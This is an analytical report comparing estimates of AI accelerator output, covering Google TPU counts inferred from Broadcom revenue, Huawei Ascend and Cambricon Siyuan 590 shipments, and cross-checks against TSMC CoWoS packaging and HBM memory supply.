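In December, though, Omdia (2024) gave a range of $6 billion to $9 billion for the spending, depending on how Broadcom's AI revenue splits between computing and networking. At Epoch AI's average price, $9 billion would buy 2.5 million chips. The two spending estimates aren't independent, since Omdia also relies on the revenue of the cloud companies' chip partners, according to Electronic Specifier's *Google Cloud’s TPUs race to rival NVIDIA’s AI chips*.

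Part of the gap may come from the delay between making a chip and putting it into operation. heise online describes Omdia's 1.5 million as chips put into operation. The comparable Epoch AI figure would be 1.98 million if that delay were three months and 1.68 million if it were six.

There is also some reason to doubt Omdia's count. It gives Meta about 1.5 million custom chips as well, but Meta's $987 million would cover that many only if each cost $660 or less. The cheapest TPU in Epoch AI's model costs at least $700 just to make. Meta's chips may be much simpler, but Omdia may also have counted too many or included more than one year's purchases.

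The GF Securities count of 2.76 million TPUs, by contrast, implies too low an average price. Dividing $7.9 billion by that count gives about $2,900 each, barely more than the price of a v5e, so almost none of the chips could be v5ps. The count would fit Epoch AI's mix of chips if Broadcom's margin were about 45%, while Omdia's 1.5 million would fit if the margin were about 70%. Disagreement about the margin alone could therefore explain the whole range of estimates.

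The GF Securities and Epoch AI estimates are much closer for 2025. Epoch AI counts 2.35 million TPUs up to 2 November, which would rise to about 2.86 million by the end of the year at October's rate. GF Securities estimates 2.854 million. The match is partly luck, because GF Securities estimates that shipments grew by only 3% that year, while Epoch AI's count grew by about 30%. The Japanese bank Mizuho gives a lower estimate of about 2.4 million.

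The largest disagreement is over 2023, when TechInsights' count of two million TPUs was about twice Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's table lists Google's spending that year as $2.9 billion. At that level of spending, two million chips would have cost Google less than $1,500 each. The average production cost was about $1,200, so Broadcom's margin would have been below 20%. TechInsights could be right only if Google spent about twice as much as Epoch AI estimates, or if TechInsights was counting something else as a TPU.

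### JP Morgan's packaging estimate

JP Morgan estimated that Broadcom used 70,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024 and 96,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's figures are 51,000 and 81,000, but they cover only Google's TPUs, while JP Morgan's include chips for Broadcom's other customers.

Those customers probably don't explain the whole difference. Google accounted for about 88% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2024. If it also used 88% of the wafers, it used about 61,500, still 21% more than Epoch AI's figure. In 2025 Google's share of revenue was about 90%, and the same calculation gives 86,000 wafers, only 7% more than Epoch AI's figure.

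With the same number of chips per wafer, JP Morgan's figure would imply about 2.6 million TPUs in 2024, close to the DIGITIMES forecast. This is a weak reason to think Epoch AI's count for that year may be low, since other customers' chips may need more packaging per dollar than TPUs do, and some wafers packaged late in the year became chips sold the next year. 李's *摩根大通：定制芯片2027年出货占比将超GPU* reports that JP Morgan's analysts have described the TPU supply chain as hard for outsiders to follow.

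### How the assumed mix changed computing power by a third

In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its TPU estimates after feedback from experts. The revision raised the estimated number of chips by 5%, their total cost by 3%, and their computing power by 36%.

Epoch AI mainly changed its estimate of the mix of TPU versions. It had assumed that Broadcom moved gradually from one TPU to the next, as Nvidia does with its GPUs. The experts said production switches quickly, with little overlap. In the revised model, Broadcom phases out the v5e around the end of 2024, and the v6e becomes the main product by early 2025.

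Moving spending from the v5e to the v6e lowers the total number of chips but raises the total in H100e. A billion dollars buys about 370,000 v5es, which count as 73,000 H100e, or 246,000 v6es, which count as 229,000 H100e.

Epoch AI also lowered its range for Broadcom's margin, from 50–70% to 50–65% for the years after fiscal 2023. At the midpoints, that lowers the estimated price of each chip and raises the count by about 6%, so the margin could account for the whole increase in units. The 29% rise in computing power per chip came from the change in the mix of models, because a lower margin reduces every model's price by the same proportion.

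A total unit count from Google would not have revealed this error. The old and new estimates of that count are so close that both could have matched it, even though one implied over a third more computing power than the other. Checking the H100e figure would require Google to publish a count for each generation.

### Estimates for 2026

*Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. That puts the second quarter at about 485,000. Epoch AI's January table lists almost as many TPUs, 780,000, for the third quarter of 2025, but they amounted to only about 800,000 H100e. The total reached 2 million H100e a year later because Broadcom had moved from the v6e to more powerful chips.

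Estimating the number of TPUs from Broadcom's revenue has become harder. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* describes growing shipments of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, and HSBC expected Google to account for only 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026. Broadcom also sells complete racks to Anthropic, so some of its revenue now comes from equipment other than TPUs.

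The banks' forecasts for all of 2026 are high compared with Epoch AI's quarterly figures. UBS forecast 3.7 million TPUs, according to MEXC, and GF Securities forecast 4.5 million. Mizuho forecast 4.3 million, 龙 reports in *博通大跌之际，这家投行放出“大卫星”*.

Epoch AI's estimates for the two quarters add up to about 1.3 million chips. UBS's forecast therefore requires another 2.4 million in the other six months of the year, or 400,000 a month, compared with about 270,000 a month in the third quarter. GF Securities' forecast requires almost 540,000 a month.

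Whether that is plausible depends on which months Epoch AI's quarters cover. Broadcom's fiscal third quarter ended on 2 August. If Epoch AI used fiscal quarters, five of the six remaining months fall between August and December, when shipments were probably still growing, and UBS's forecast is achievable. If it used calendar quarters, and the first quarter was similar to the second, Broadcom would have to ship 1.9 million TPUs in the fourth quarter to meet the forecast, 2.4 times as many as in the third. The forecasts may also include TPUs supplied by MediaTek, Google's second supplier, which Epoch AI's figure leaves out.

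Mizuho's number deserves particular caution because the same survey of suppliers produced a forecast of 35 million TPUs in 2028. Mizuho's own model had about 7 million custom chips, and Counterpoint Research expected only about 15 million from all the large cloud companies together.

### What the companies have said

No public statement by Google, Broadcom or Anthropic is yet enough to check any of these counts. The closest is Anthropic's plan to use up to a million TPUs, which doesn't show how many have arrived. Design Drifter's *Broadcom Reveals $21 Billion Mystery Customer* (2025) reports that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of Ironwood racks from Broadcom. That would be $21,000 per chip if the order covers a million TPUs, or $52,500 if it covers the 400,000 that SemiAnalysis expected Broadcom to sell directly. Neither price is reliable, because Broadcom hasn't said how many chips the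 order covers.

Later announcements give only future capacity, in gigawatts. Anthropic's April 2026 agreement with Google and Broadcom covers about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. Futurum's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* reports that by September, Broadcom put Anthropic's demand at 5 gigawatts in the next year and another 10 in the year after.

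Google has also mentioned a million chips as the number of TPUs it can link to work together (Lin, 2026, *Google scales TPU systems to 1 million chips*), but this doesn't show how many it owns.

Google's accounts may eventually provide better evidence. Google began including sales of TPUs to outside customers in its cloud revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Duprey reports that most of the revenue from these sales agreements should arrive in 2027. Anyone who estimates TPU numbers from this revenue will have to avoid counting chips twice, since a TPU that Google buys from Broadcom and then resells appears in both companies' revenue.

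## Huawei and Cambricon: estimates for Chinese accelerators

Estimates of how many Ascend accelerators Huawei made in 2025 range from 200,000 to 805,000. Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, doesn't appear to have published a count. Its much smaller rival Cambricon reports unit sales, so its 2025 total is known to within several percent.

Huawei's main AI chips in 2024 and 2025 were the Ascend 910B and the newer 910C. For 2024, the estimates that Epoch AI collected mostly agree. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr reported about 400,000 units of the 910B, and SemiAnalysis and Bernstein each estimated 450,000, but the Financial Times reported only 200,000. Only SemiAnalysis estimated the 910C, at about 50,000 units.

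The estimates for 2025 differ much more:

| Source | 910B | 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Mizuho | no split | no split | 700,000 |
| Financial Times | 300,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Bloomberg | no figure | about 300,000 | no figure |
| US Commerce Department | no split | no split | 200,000 |

Mizuho's figure, from TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025), also includes the older 910A. The Financial Times figures are Huawei's production plan, which Tsai and Li report in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. Bloomberg's figure covers only the 910C, so it isn't comparable with the others' totals.

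### Forecasts, dies and foreign parts

Most of these figures are forecasts or plans. Mizuho published its forecast in May 2025. SemiAnalysis' count comes from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published in September with almost four months of the year left. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the analyst Chris McGuire describes the Commerce Department's 200,000 as the most Huawei could make that year. Huawei may have exceeded its own plan, which would explain why the Financial Times figure is low. But to reach SemiAnalysis' total, it would have had to make four times as many chips as the Commerce Department thought possible.

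Confusion between dies and packages can't explain a fourfold gap either. A 910B has one logic die and a 910C has two. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reports that 2.9 million dies would be enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which fits exactly:

800,000 × 1 + 1.05 million × 2 = 2.9 million

Counting dies instead of packages would therefore at most double a total. SemiAnalysis counts packages, since it gives the number of dies separately. But the mix of chips affects how its estimate compares with Bernstein's. SemiAnalysis' total is 15% higher in packages but 39% higher in dies, at 1.46 million dies against 1.05 million.

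A more promising explanation, suggested by Epoch AI, is that the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 may cover only chips made by China's own supply chain. Huawei had also obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in breach of US export controls. Those dies alone could have supplied all the Ascends that SemiAnalysis counts for 2024 and 2025, which together require about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if one in five packages failed. Huawei could therefore have shipped 805,000 Ascends in 2025 even if Chinese factories could make the dies for only 200,000.

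Notebookcheck reports that specialists who took apart a 910C found TSMC dies and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. The Financial Times figures may leave out chips with TSMC dies too, because Tsai and Li describe the 910C as a product of SMIC, China's leading chip foundry.

This explanation works only if the Commerce Department ignored where the memory came from. According to Patel and colleagues, China's main memory maker, CXMT, had shipped little HBM by September 2025. A count of Ascends with no foreign parts would therefore have been close to zero.

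Patel and colleagues also reject 200,000 as an estimate of what SMIC could supply. They calculate that a single-digit percentage of SMIC's advanced capacity would be enough for more than a million Ascend dies, and they expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. Both figures are hard to reconcile with the same article's claim that Huawei's output would have been much lower without the TSMC dies.

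Part of the disagreement about SMIC comes from yield, the share of dies that work. Mizuho estimated about 30% for the 910C, while the Financial Times reported nearly 40%. The higher yield would give about a third more chips from the same number of wafers. SMIC's yield doesn't affect the number of dies that TSMC had already delivered.

Memory supply did not limit Huawei to 200,000 chips either, since Patel and colleagues estimate that China had bought enough foreign memory, mostly in late 2024, for 1.6 million 910Cs. Zafar, in *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, reports that industry sources told the think tank CSIS that Huawei might have enough dies for a million 910Cs. These are estimates of how many chips Huawei could have made rather than its actual output, but they suggest that the Commerce Department's figure is either very narrow in scope or too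 low.

### Why Epoch AI chose the higher count

Epoch AI's best estimate for 2025 is about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, which is close to SemiAnalysis' split. Epoch AI has more confidence in SemiAnalysis than in the other analysts because the firm has expertise in semiconductors and its published analysis is far more detailed. The other analysts' figures are public only as numbers in news reports.

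Epoch AI's 800,000 is therefore not independent of SemiAnalysis' 805,000. Notebookcheck's figure of 653,000 910Cs exactly matches SemiAnalysis' number, so it probably isn't independent either.

The choice matters more for computing power than for the number of chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 0.35 H100e per 910B and 0.77 per 910C. At those rates, SemiAnalysis' counts come to about 556,000 H100e and Bernstein's to about 392,000. Epoch AI's own estimate is 530,000, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

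Bernstein's mix is therefore well outside the interval. Epoch AI set its ranges for the unit counts by judgement, after reading the analysts' estimates, and then combined them with the uncertainty in the chips' specifications. The resulting interval allows for moderate errors in SemiAnalysis' view but gives little weight to the possibility that Bernstein is right. A range that covered both firms' estimates would extend below 400,000. The difference is small in a world total, because the designers that Epoch AI covers sold over 10 million H100e in 2025.

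### IDC's counts and Huawei's own statements

In October 2026, Reuters reported shipment counts from the market-research firm IDC. These counts are a better test because they cover periods that had already ended. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), IDC estimates that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025.

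The count for early 2025 is higher than the Commerce Department's figure for the whole year. If shipments grew at a steady rate between the two periods, Huawei shipped about 415,000 in the second half of 2025 and about 715,000 over the year. The full-year figure is close to Bernstein's and Mizuho's 700,000, 11% below SemiAnalysis' count and almost 80% above the plan that the Financial Times reported.

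But IDC may be counting more kinds of chip than the others. It estimates that Nvidia shipped 678,000 in China in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier, which implies about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to April 2025, or about 400,000 H20s at Epoch AI's average price. Even with January's sales added, H20s probably account for less than half of IDC's 1.2 million.

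The figure for 2026 is even harder to explain with Nvidia's flagship chips. *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Nvidia had not delivered any of the H200s that Chinese customers ordered. IDC didn't specify which products it included, so it may have counted cheaper cards, or chips that reached China through other countries.

If IDC's figures include small Huawei chips, they overstate the number of 910Bs and 910Cs. But small chips would have to make up about two-thirds of Huawei's shipments in early 2025 to bring the rest down to 100,000, half of the Commerce Department's annual figure of 200,000. IDC's counts are therefore good evidence against the Commerce Department's figure, but they don't show whether the right number is nearer to 600,000 or 800,000.

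ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. But IDC puts Nvidia ahead by 106,000 units in the first half of 2026. Both claims could be right if Huawei overtook Nvidia after June, if Xu meant revenue, or if IDC counts Nvidia products that Huawei leaves out. Huawei also acknowledged that Nvidia's share in China is hard to measure.

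For the whole of 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | cheaper, slower memory instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI points out that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. The two figures are not fully independent, because the 750,000 950PRs in Epoch AI's total come from another press report of Huawei's plans. To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would also have to ship about 930,000 chips in the second half, 62% more than IDC counted in the first. At the steady growth rate used above, it would ship about 790,000, bringing the total to 1.36 million.

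Huawei's expected revenue of $12 billion would come to only $8,000 per chip if it sold all 1.5 million chips. That looks low, because Cambricon earned about $8,500 for a chip with less than half the computing power of the average Ascend in Epoch AI's 2026 mix. Either Huawei will sell fewer than 1.5 million, or the revenue figure excludes chips it keeps for its own data centres.

SemiAnalysis' forecast for 2026 has held up less well than its count for 2025. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that, without smuggling, a shortage of HBM would force China to make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. They expected CXMT to supply enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. By IDC's count, Huawei shipped about twice that many chips in the first six months of 2026. The forecast may have been too low because half of the year's chips, according to Epoch AI's table, don't need HBM.

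The new chips also make unit counts a poor measure of growth in computing power. The 950 performs about half as many 8-bit operations as an H100, which makes it less powerful than the 910C, at 0.77 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output grows by 88% in units between 2025 and 2026 but by only 66% in computing power, to 880,000 H100e.

### The Horinger data centre

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) measured the cooling equipment visible in satellite images of one of Huawei's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia, to estimate how much power its servers could use. Four buildings have enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts, and three of the four appear to be running. The estimate assumes the racks are about 76% occupied, the reported rate for the surrounding district (Epoch AI, *Huawei Horinger*,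 2026).

Cottier and Bye estimated chip counts from power by assuming that Huawei filled each building with the mix of Ascends it was selling four months earlier, according to Epoch AI's sales estimates. This gives about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

The mix comes from Epoch AI's sales estimates, so the site can't be used to check the split between the two chips in those estimates, only whether the total is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by March 2026, so Horinger would hold about 11% of them. If Bloomberg's 300,000 is right for 2025 instead of Epoch AI's 600,000, the share rises to about 17%. Neither share is implausible for one of the largest sites in China, so Horinger doesn't help to choose between the two estimates.

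Horinger fits less well with the lowest estimates. Its 113,000 chips would be more than half of the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 for 2025, and Cottier and Bye think another Huawei site, in Wuhu, probably has at least as much computing power. But some of these chips date from 2024 or early 2026, and the lower end of the interval for Horinger is only about 50,000. IDC's shipment counts are stronger evidence against the Commerce Department's figure.

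### Cambricon's reported units

Cambricon's annual report for 2025 came out on 12 March 2026. It gives 127,673 units produced and 117,436 sold, along with growth rates that reveal the previous year's numbers. Almost all of Cambricon's revenue comes from one data-centre chip, the Siyuan 590, but the unit counts also include small edge chips for other devices. Epoch AI removes them in four steps:

1. Production grew by 409.84% in 2025, so Cambricon made 127,673 ÷ 5.0984 = 25,042 chips in 2024. Epoch AI treats these as Siyuan 590s.
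2. Sales grew by 201.57%, so Cambricon sold about 38,900 chips in 2024. Epoch AI treats the other 13,900 as edge chips.
3. Edge revenue in 2024 was 6.54 million yuan, or about 471 yuan per chip. At the same price, the 3.39 million yuan of edge revenue in 2025 represents about 7,200 chips.
4. That leaves 117,436 − 7,200, or about 110,200, Siyuan 590s sold in 2025.

The estimate is weakest for 2024, because the production figure covers all of Cambricon's products. Cambricon may have sold more chips than it made that year by using stock left over from 2023, so the 13,900 may not all be edge chips.

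Some evidence supports Epoch AI's reading. IDC and others had estimated that Cambricon shipped 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s in 2024. Cambricon's largest customer, probably ByteDance, accounted for 79.1% of that year's revenue, and ByteDance bought about 20,000 chips, according to separate reports. Those purchases would be 80% of 25,042 chips but only about half of 38,900.

The problem barely affects the count for 2025. If Cambricon sold no edge chips, it sold 117,436 Siyuan 590s. If edge chips cost half as much as Epoch AI assumes, it sold twice as many of them, and the count falls to about 103,000. Both figures are within 7% of the central estimate.

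Without Cambricon's figures, an estimate based on revenue and the 2024 price would have overstated the number of chips sold in 2025 by about 26%. Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 13)* (2026) reports that revenue rose 453% in 2025, to 6.5 billion yuan. Nearly all of it came from data-centre products, which implies an average price of about 58,800 yuan for a Siyuan 590, 26% more than in 2024. Epoch AI suggests that the price rose because ByteDance had received a large discount in 2024 and the US restrictions on the H20 then increased demand for Chinese chips.

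| Assumed price in 2025 | Siyuan 590s | Difference from 110,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 46,560 yuan (2024 average) | 139,000 | +26% |
| 60,000 yuan (low end of reported market prices) | 108,000 | −2% |
| 80,000 yuan (high end of reported market prices) | 81,000 | −27% |

Even with the exact revenue, an analyst could therefore have been off by a quarter in either direction. Epoch AI cites Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan, IDC and SemiAnalysis as corroboration for its Cambricon estimates but doesn't give their 2025 figures, so readers can compare only the 2024 estimates with the annual report.

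Cambricon's computing power is less certain than its unit count. Epoch AI's ratio of 0.26 H100e per chip, based on a reported speed of 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, gives a 2025 total of about 29,000 H100e. A performance score from Bernstein implies a speed of about 560 trillion, and a slide attributed to one of Cambricon's founders implies about 690 trillion if the chip runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The slide's figure would raise the total to about 38,000 H100e, still less than a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei.

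Bloomberg reported that Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 units in 2026, including up to 300,000 Siyuan 590s and newer 690s. IDC gives Cambricon 5% of the Chinese market in the first half, which is about 100,000 chips. That is nearly as many as in all of 2025, but Cambricon would have to ship another 400,000 in the second half to reach its target.

Epoch AI leaves out several Chinese chipmakers that IDC counts. By IDC's figures, Alibaba's chip unit had 7% of the market, Baidu 4% and the chip designer Hygon 3%. Together they shipped about 280,000 accelerators in six months, almost three times as many as Cambricon.

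## Checking the counts against packaging and memory supply

Nobody can make an accelerator without its parts, so the supply of parts limits every count:

chips made × input per chip ≤ input available

If a count violates this rule, at least one of the count, the assumed input per chip and the supply estimate is wrong. A count that satisfies the rule may still be too high or too low.

The rule is a useful check only for inputs that go mostly into accelerators, which include HBM and TSMC's CoWoS packaging but not advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 10% of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2025, so even doubling every chip count would leave 80% for phones and other products. Logic dies can also be made long before the chips are finished. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) explains that Nvidia ordered H100 wafers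 early, and TSMC stored them until it had the capacity to package them.

### The inputs for a million B200s

Epoch AI rearranges the packaging and memory formulas to find what a given number of chips needs:

CoWoS wafers = units ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM in dollars = units × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Yield appears in both because a failed package also ruins the memory inside it.

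For Nvidia's B200, Epoch AI assumes 192 GB of memory at about $15 per gigabyte and a packaging yield of 65% to 95%. Chan, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain*, a Morgan Stanley research note, estimate 14 packages per wafer for the B300, a similar Blackwell chip. At the midpoint yield of 80%, a million B200s need:

1,000,000 ÷ (14 × 0.80) = 89,000 wafers

1,000,000 × 192 × $15 ÷ 0.80 = $3.6 billion of HBM

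That is about 14% of the CoWoS wafers and 10% of the HBM that Epoch AI estimates were available in 2025. At a 95% yield, the same chips need 75,000 wafers and $3.0 billion of memory, and at 65% they need 110,000 wafers and $4.4 billion. A million H200s would need only about 38,000 wafers, because 27 of them fit on a wafer and their simpler packaging rarely fails.

### How Epoch AI estimates supply

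For CoWoS, Epoch AI starts from analysts' figures for the end of each year: 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month in 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 in 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 in 2025. It assumes steady growth between those points and adds up the months, which gives about 640,000 wafers for 2025.

The HBM estimate relies on a statement by the memory maker Micron that the world market was about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. The quarterly figures come from dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by its estimated share of the market. They are less reliable than the annual figures because the market shares come from a single research firm, Counterpoint.

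Epoch AI then matches chips to the quarter in which they used the supply. It assumes that logic wafers are finished about ten weeks before a chip is sold, and that packaging, which uses the memory, starts about eight weeks before the sale. It therefore assigns two-thirds of the packaging and memory used for each quarter's sales to the previous quarter. For example, if Nvidia sold 900,000 chips between January and March, 600,000 would count against the supply from October to December.

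### Chips packaged but not sold

Chips that Nvidia made but couldn't sell also used packaging and memory, so Epoch AI adds them back. These include the H20s that Nvidia wrote down in 2025 and the H200s it still had in stock at the end of that year. Companies record inventory at production cost, so Epoch AI estimated the number of H20s by dividing the write-down by roughly $2,700 to $3,200 per chip, rather than the selling price. The result matches separate reports of how many H20s the export restrictions had left unsold.

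The unsold H20s and H200s total about 1.35 million chips, which would have needed about 52,000 packaging wafers. That is 8% of the 2025 supply, although TSMC packaged some of the H20s in late 2024.

Epoch AI had to guess when Nvidia made these chips. It assumes that Nvidia completed nearly half of the unsold H20s between December 2024 and February 2025. That means TSMC would have packaged those in the last quarter of 2024, and most of the rest early in the first quarter of 2025. In each of those two quarters, the unsold H20s account for roughly a tenth of all CoWoS capacity.

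### How much of the supply the counts use

For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and 90% of the world's HBM by value, so the chip counts fit within the available supply. These figures come from a simulation that draws the uncertain inputs 10,000 times. Epoch AI reports that the chips needed more CoWoS than was available in almost none of the draws, and more HBM than was available in about 5%.

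Use comes much closer to supply in individual quarters. CoWoS use reached 98% in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, when a sizeable share of the draws exceeded supply. It then fell to between 83% and 86% as TSMC added capacity. HBM use rose to 92% in the third quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth.

The packaging lines were plausibly full around the turn of 2025, since TSMC said at the time that it couldn't meet demand. But if four designers used 98% or 99% of the capacity, almost none was left for anyone else. Chan and colleagues attribute about 6% of CoWoS demand in 2024 to customers outside the four accelerator lines, even excluding Marvell, a chip designer that did some of its work for Amazon. The four designers' estimated share for those two quarters is therefore perhaps five percentage points too high. The chip counts could be slightly too high, but the assumed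 timing of the unsold H20s could explain the whole excess.

The unused part of the supply also limits how many accelerators Epoch AI could have missed. In 2025 about 83,000 CoWoS wafers were left over, enough for 1.2 to 2.4 million more accelerators at 14 to 29 packages per wafer. The number it missed is probably much lower, because Chan and colleagues assign only about 46,000 wafers to the other customers, and some of those wafers were for other kinds of chip. This limit doesn't cover accelerators packaged by companies other than TSMC.

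### The unassigned memory in late 2024

Epoch AI could not assign about $2.65 billion of HBM, 36% of the world's total for the last quarter of 2024, to any of the four designers. It attributes much of this to Chinese companies stockpiling memory before US export controls took effect that December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to China in December. If each stack held 16 GB, priced at $12 to $15 per gigabyte, the stacks were worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, or half to nearly two-thirds of the value of the unassigned memory.

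Epoch AI assumed the stacks were 16 GB because Huawei's Ascend 910B carries four stacks of that size. If the shipped stacks were 24 GB each, the shipments would have been worth $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion, which is most of the gap.

Stockpiling in December can't explain the HBM left unassigned earlier in the year. The four designers used 64% to 68% of HBM in each quarter of 2024, leaving about a third unassigned. That share hardly changed in the fourth quarter, but the unassigned amount grew by about $1 billion because the whole market grew. December's shipments to China account for only about a quarter of the roughly $6 billion of HBM left unassigned over the year. The rest probably includes earlier Chinese purchases, memory for other designers' chips and memory that buyers had not yet used.

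The fall in the unassigned share in early 2025 is better evidence of Chinese buying. The share dropped to 15%, or about $940 million, in the first quarter under the new controls. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes the tighter market both to the loss of Chinese demand and to American designers making chips with more memory.

At four stacks per logic die, the 7 million stacks shipped in December would be enough for 1.75 million dies. SemiAnalysis' disputed count of 805,000 Huawei Ascends in 2025 requires 1.46 million, so those shipments alone would have supplied enough memory. But SemiAnalysis is the source of both the chip count and the memory estimate, so this shows only that its figures are consistent with each other.

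### Wafer estimates from the banks

Banks estimate how many CoWoS wafers each designer uses, so the comparison can be made for each designer and not only for the total. The JP Morgan figures in the table come from Epoch AI, which doesn't give a JP Morgan figure for Nvidia in 2025.

| CoWoS wafers | Epoch AI | JP Morgan | Morgan Stanley (Chan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 | 200,000 |
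| Nvidia, 2025 | 377,000 | – | 425,000 |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 | 40,000 |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 | 60,000 |

For Nvidia in 2024, the three estimates are within 7% of one another. Morgan Stanley's figure for 2025 is 13% above Epoch AI's, but it includes 35,000 wafers packaged by Amkor rather than TSMC. Without those wafers, Morgan Stanley's figure is 390,000, only 3% above Epoch AI's. Because Amkor now packages some of Nvidia's wafers, TSMC's packaging capacity is no longer a strict limit on Nvidia's output.

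The estimates for AMD in 2024 differ by more than 20%. Epoch AI's is the highest, and it looks high compared with AMD's revenue. At Morgan Stanley's 12 chips per wafer, 49,000 wafers would hold about 570,000 working MI300s, but AMD's revenue corresponds to only about 400,000. Part of this gap is probably chips that AMD packaged in 2024 but sold later or couldn't sell. In 2025, AMD wrote down $800 million of its MI308X, a version for China, and later reversed part of the write-down when it received export licences.

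TrendForce has estimated each designer's share of HBM spending in 2025:

| Share of HBM by value, 2025 | Epoch AI | TrendForce |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 69% | 68% |
| AMD | 7% | 10% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Amazon | 6% | 8% |
| Everyone else | 10% | 5% |

The figures for Nvidia agree closely. A difference of three percentage points matters much more for AMD, because it amounts to about $1 billion of memory. At $15 per gigabyte, that would supply roughly 240,000 chips with 288 GB each, more than half the number of accelerators AMD sold in 2024.

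### Starting from packaging capacity

Packaging data can also produce a chip count directly. De Vries-Gao (2025) did this in *Artificial intelligence*, a commentary in the energy journal *Joule*, to estimate AI's electricity use. He took analysts' estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity (126,500 wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024) and of Nvidia's share of it (44% in 2023 and 48% in 2024). These imply about 55,300 wafers for Nvidia in 2023 and 158,100 in 2024.

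He assumed that Nvidia split its 2023 wafers equally between Hopper and Ampere (the A100's generation), and that a wafer holds 28 Ampere or 29 Hopper chips with no losses. For 2024 he assigned 43,000 wafers to Blackwell and the other 115,100 to Hopper. The table compares the results with Epoch AI's revenue-based counts, including the chip versions for China.

| | De Vries-Gao, chips packaged | Epoch AI, chips sold |
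|---|---|---|
| Ampere, 2023 | 774,000 | 286,000 |
| Hopper, 2023 | 802,000 | 1.00 million |
| Hopper, 2024 | 3.34 million | 3.63 million |
| Total | 4.91 million | 4.92 million |

The totals are almost identical, even though de Vries-Gao used neither Nvidia's revenue nor any price. The split between generations in 2023 is much less reliable. Nvidia said A100 sales were at their "tail end" by September of that year, so an equal split probably assigns too many wafers to Ampere.

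The match is also partly luck, because de Vries-Gao counts chips when they are packaged and Epoch AI counts them when they are sold. By Epoch AI's estimates, TSMC packaged about 450,000 Hoppers in 2024 that Nvidia sold early the next year, plus about 300,000 of the H20s that Nvidia never sold. If we add these to Epoch AI's total and subtract the smaller number of chips packaged in 2022 and sold in 2023, de Vries-Gao's total is 10% to 13% below the adjusted figure.

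Nvidia's share of capacity could easily account for that. If Nvidia used 192,000 wafers in 2024, which is JP Morgan's figure, the same method gives 4.3 million Hoppers instead of 3.34 million.

For Blackwell, de Vries-Gao assumed seven working packages per wafer because of early production problems, which gives 301,000 chips. Nvidia's first $11 billion of Blackwell revenue implies a similar number, 260,000 to 330,000. But Morgan Stanley estimated 14 packages per wafer, which would give 602,000 chips from the same wafers, so the match depends heavily on the assumed losses.

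His AMD count for 2024, 393,000 chips, is also close to the 400,000 or so implied by AMD's revenue. His 2023 count of 167,000 is more doubtful, because he assumes that AMD used 10,400 wafers, all for its MI200 series, while Chan and colleagues attribute only 7,000 to AMD's accelerators. They list another 3,000 for Xilinx, AMD's reprogrammable-chip business, which de Vries-Gao's figure may include.

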